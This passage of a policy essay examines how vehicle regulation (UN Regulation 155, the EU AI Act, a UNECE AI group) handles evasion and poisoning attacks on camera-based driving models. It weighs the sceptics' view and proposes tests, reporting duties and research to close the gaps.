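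GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force invited its members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, the regulation's list of threats and protective measures. A refresh could add evasion and poisoning attacks to the list.

A separate UN group on AI has existed since 2025. The United Kingdom and Germany proposed it because manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), approval authorities and their technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how such systems are developed.

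The proposal called for guidance on best practice, but in March 2026 the terms changed to a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026). The European Commission's representative doubted whether this would still meet the needs of some countries. Sweden supported the new terms but said someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI. Canada had been more cautious in January, when its representative encouraged experts to work with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026)).

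The group missed its original target of June 2026 for finishing the document and now has until June 2027. According to UNECE, the outline from August covers risks at each stage from specification and training to operation, and draws on ISO/PAS 8800 and Regulations 155 and 156. The document would help an authority ask a manufacturer better questions, but because it will not contain requirements, it would not give the authority a reason to refuse approval if the answers are poor.

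### What practitioners report

The available surveys cover machine learning in industry generally, so their results are only indirect evidence about vehicles. A comparable survey of carmakers from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports on interviews with 28 organisations. Most practitioners had not yet come to terms with attacks on machine learning, and they lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. The interviews took place before Dede and colleagues made their recommendations in 2021 and before UN Regulation 155 applied to new vehicle types, so carmakers may well be better prepared now.

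Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they worried about. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to become targets, differed from others in how many defences they used. If exposure or the expectation of attack leads organisations to adopt more defences, a carmaker that has never recognised an attack will invest little in them, including the monitoring it would need to recognise one.

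Prior knowledge of machine-learning security also influenced how people perceived the threats. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a team of experienced network specialists could therefore analyze a car's internal messages carefully and never list a poisoned training set as a threat.

With 139 people chosen at random, a result of 50% would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. But practitioners who agree to answer questions about security may be more interested in it than their colleagues, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

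Practitioners' low concern about AI security could be reasonable. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the attacks that academics study with how companies use AI. It suggests that the low to medium concern found in earlier work may reflect a small attack surface, because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

This explanation only partly fits cars. Their models' weights are usually secret, and outsiders rarely see the models' scores. But anyone can change what a car's camera captures, and anyone who buys or rents the car can test stickers on private land for as long as they like. Attackers have much less opportunity to practise against a bank's fraud detector.

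### Expertise, secrecy and access

A full assessment of a sign recogniser requires the ability to write an evasion attack, an understanding of the car's tracker and brakes, and knowledge of how to run a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Few people have all three. Manufacturers can form mixed teams, but an approval authority in a small country may have nobody with experience of attacking neural networks. It will tend to examine what it can judge, such as whether the manufacturer has a procedure and has followed it.

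Supplier secrecy limits even an expert team. For other products, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This duty is in the part of the Act on the obligations of providers and other parties, which the provisions for vehicles do not carry over, according to Taylor Wessing. A carmaker therefore still depends on its bargaining power, which may be weak if only two or three suppliers offer a suitable recogniser.

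Separate approval of components could give an authority direct contact with the supplier. The British concept from August 2026 is too narrow for this because, according to UNECE's summary, it covers only components that draw power or read data through approved interfaces. That would probably exclude a recogniser whose output affects the brakes. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, opposes separate approval for components that a vehicle already needs for its own approval. It argues that security depends on how parts of the vehicle interact and that the carmaker can see the whole system architecture. This is a good argument for testing complete vehicles, but a carmaker that knows how a recogniser connects to the brakes may still not know where its training images came from.

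Independent researchers have even less access. They can buy a car and test it from outside, as Wang and colleagues did, but they usually cannot see which part of the car stopped an attack. They therefore do not know which updates could remove that protection.

Few results become public, because manufacturers have little reason to publish their weaknesses and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report could help an attacker. But a manufacturer could publish that a recogniser missed 3 of 100 stop signs under a named class of attack, and give the speed and lighting, without revealing the attack pattern. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether cars are improving from year to year, and each manufacturer has to discover the same mistakes for itself. Alagarswamy and colleagues, for example, published the method and results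 of BSI's trial audit in detail, but they had trained the classifier themselves.

### Does ordinary car hacking matter more?

A sceptic could accept that all these gaps exist and still doubt that they are urgent. Fernández Llorca et al. knew of no poisoning incident in practice, and the events they list involving vehicles on real roads, or in conditions close to that, were probably not attacks. Most published stickers designed to hide road signs from detection had no effect on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

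Conventional hacking also offers criminals more than attacking a machine-learning model does. Thieves can steal some cars by relaying the signal of a wireless key, which pays much better than making a car miss a stop sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove the sign or throw a stone from a bridge. An intruder on an update server could reach every car in a fleet, while a sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it. The sceptic would therefore have a manufacturer's next ten security engineers protect keys, servers and internal networks.

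An attack on a learned component may go unrecognised. If a sticker on a stop sign makes a car miss the sign, the car looks like one with imperfect software. By the time someone investigates, the sticker may be gone, and the car may not have stored the image. Other drivers still see a normal stop sign, so they have no reason to report it, as they would if the sign had been removed.

The value of incident counts as evidence therefore depends on how likely investigators are to recognise an attack. Suppose there are ten attacks a year. If investigators have a 90% chance of recognising each one, a year with no recognised attacks is practically impossible. If the chance is 10%, such a year happens about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At that 10% rate, someone who initially thought "no attacks" and "ten attacks a year" equally likely would still give "ten attacks a year" a probability of about 26% after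 a year with no recognised attacks.

The reply explains why there might be hidden attacks but provides no evidence that there are any, and the same argument could be made about any threat that leaves no trace. Also, attackers who want attention or a ransom would have to reveal what they did.

On present evidence, the sceptic is probably right about where most of the money should go, but that does not mean learned components need no assessment. Protecting update servers already protects model weights, and some of the missing work would take little effort, such as rating evasion attacks in the TARA and repeating an attack test after the weights change. The case for assessment would also grow stronger as cars rely more on cameras and less on drivers, because a wrong output would more often reach the brakes or steering uncorrected.

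### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Manufacturers should first measure how often investigators would recognise an attack. A manufacturer could put 30 known adversarial stickers on signs at a closed test site, drive ordinary fleet cars past them and send the resulting alarms to analysts who do not know about the test. The lack of known real attacks would be strong evidence that such attacks are rare if the analysts identified 27 of the stickers, but little evidence if they identified only three.

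Manufacturers could also look for attacks by inspecting signs that their cars missed, but a random sample would have to be large. In the earlier example, a fleet missed 1,000 stop signs a day for ordinary reasons. If inspectors examined 3,000 missed signs and found no pattern designed to fool the cars, attacks could still account for up to 0.1% of misses, or one a day. To show that there is less than one attack a month, they would need to inspect about 90,000 signs and find no such pattern, and more if they sometimes fail to recognise one.

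The manufacturer could spend much less by visiting only places where several cars suddenly miss a sign they used to detect. If there were ten such places a month and a year of visits revealed no designed pattern, the manufacturer could say that attacks of this kind probably occur at most about three times a year. These visits would not reveal attacks aimed at a single car, because other cars would still detect the sign.

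A third kind of evidence is what attackers could do if they tried. An authority could give several independent teams a current car, six months and a modest budget, but no model weights or confidential documents. If most teams learn to hide a stop sign from the car at 50 km/h, the lack of incidents reflects attackers' lack of motive, which can change quickly. If all of them fail, including teams that designed the attack for this particular car, the sceptic's case is much stronger. The teams would have to repeat the exercise after major updates and test false signs as well as hidden ones, because a car that stores signs it has already detected may resist one type of attack but not the other.

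### Gaps that rules and money could close

Some of the missing work needs no scientific progress:

- The UN could add evasion and poisoning attacks to the threats in Annex 5 of Regulation 155. Manufacturers would then have to consider them and could no longer argue that a sticker is outside the regulation.
- The EU could set a date for AI requirements in vehicle law, as it has for machinery, and carry over the duty of suppliers to provide information and access.
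- Authorities could require a comparison of the old and new versions when an update changes the weights of a component that can brake or steer the car.
- Governments could pay for a shared test laboratory, so that small countries do not each need their own specialists in attacks on neural networks.
- Manufacturers could give vetted researchers test cars and the outputs of individual models, under an agreement to report weaknesses confidentially first.
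- Authorities could publish yearly totals of tests and failures without naming the attack patterns.

Independent laboratories could also certify AI components in vehicles. *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), from the industry security standards body GlobalPlatform, proposes doing this under SESIP, an evaluation method for connected devices. The evaluation would cover the model and its weights, the code that runs before and after the model, its interfaces, and the mechanisms for updates and retraining. GlobalPlatform expects a full evaluation under Common Criteria, a more demanding international scheme, to be difficult for AI systems that keep changing.

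A carmaker could combine certificates for several components instead of repeating the whole assessment for each car. But a certificate applies to the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, so new weights, like any other update, would raise the question of whether it still applies. The proposed scope also does not list the training data, so a certified component could still have been trained on poisoned images.

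### Gaps that need research

Nobody currently knows how to prove that a large camera model contains no backdoor, or how to guarantee that it will withstand every sticker that would fit on a sign. A law cannot reasonably require either yet, because manufacturers would have to stop using such models or submit evidence that does not prove what they claim.

Researchers also need to find out which changes to a scene an attack test should allow, such as how much of a sign a sticker may cover. To set a sound limit, a committee would need to know what an attacker could put on a real sign without passers-by or the road authority noticing, and how badly each size of sticker affects current cars.

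The link between a model's error rate and danger on the road is also poorly understood. If a recogniser misses 10% of attacked stop signs, the number of crashes this causes depends on the tracker, the map, the junction, the traffic and how often people attack signs. A pass mark for adversarial accuracy is mostly a guess without at least rough estimates of these factors.

Canada's caution about regulation is justified when it comes to setting pass marks, but not when it comes to requiring reports. A manufacturer can already run a specified set of attacks on each important release and give the results to the authority, even if nobody yet knows which result is good enough. After a few years, the authority would have comparable figures from many cars and could at least identify the unusually weak ones. The attacks would have to change regularly, or manufacturers would train their models to pass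 those particular tests.
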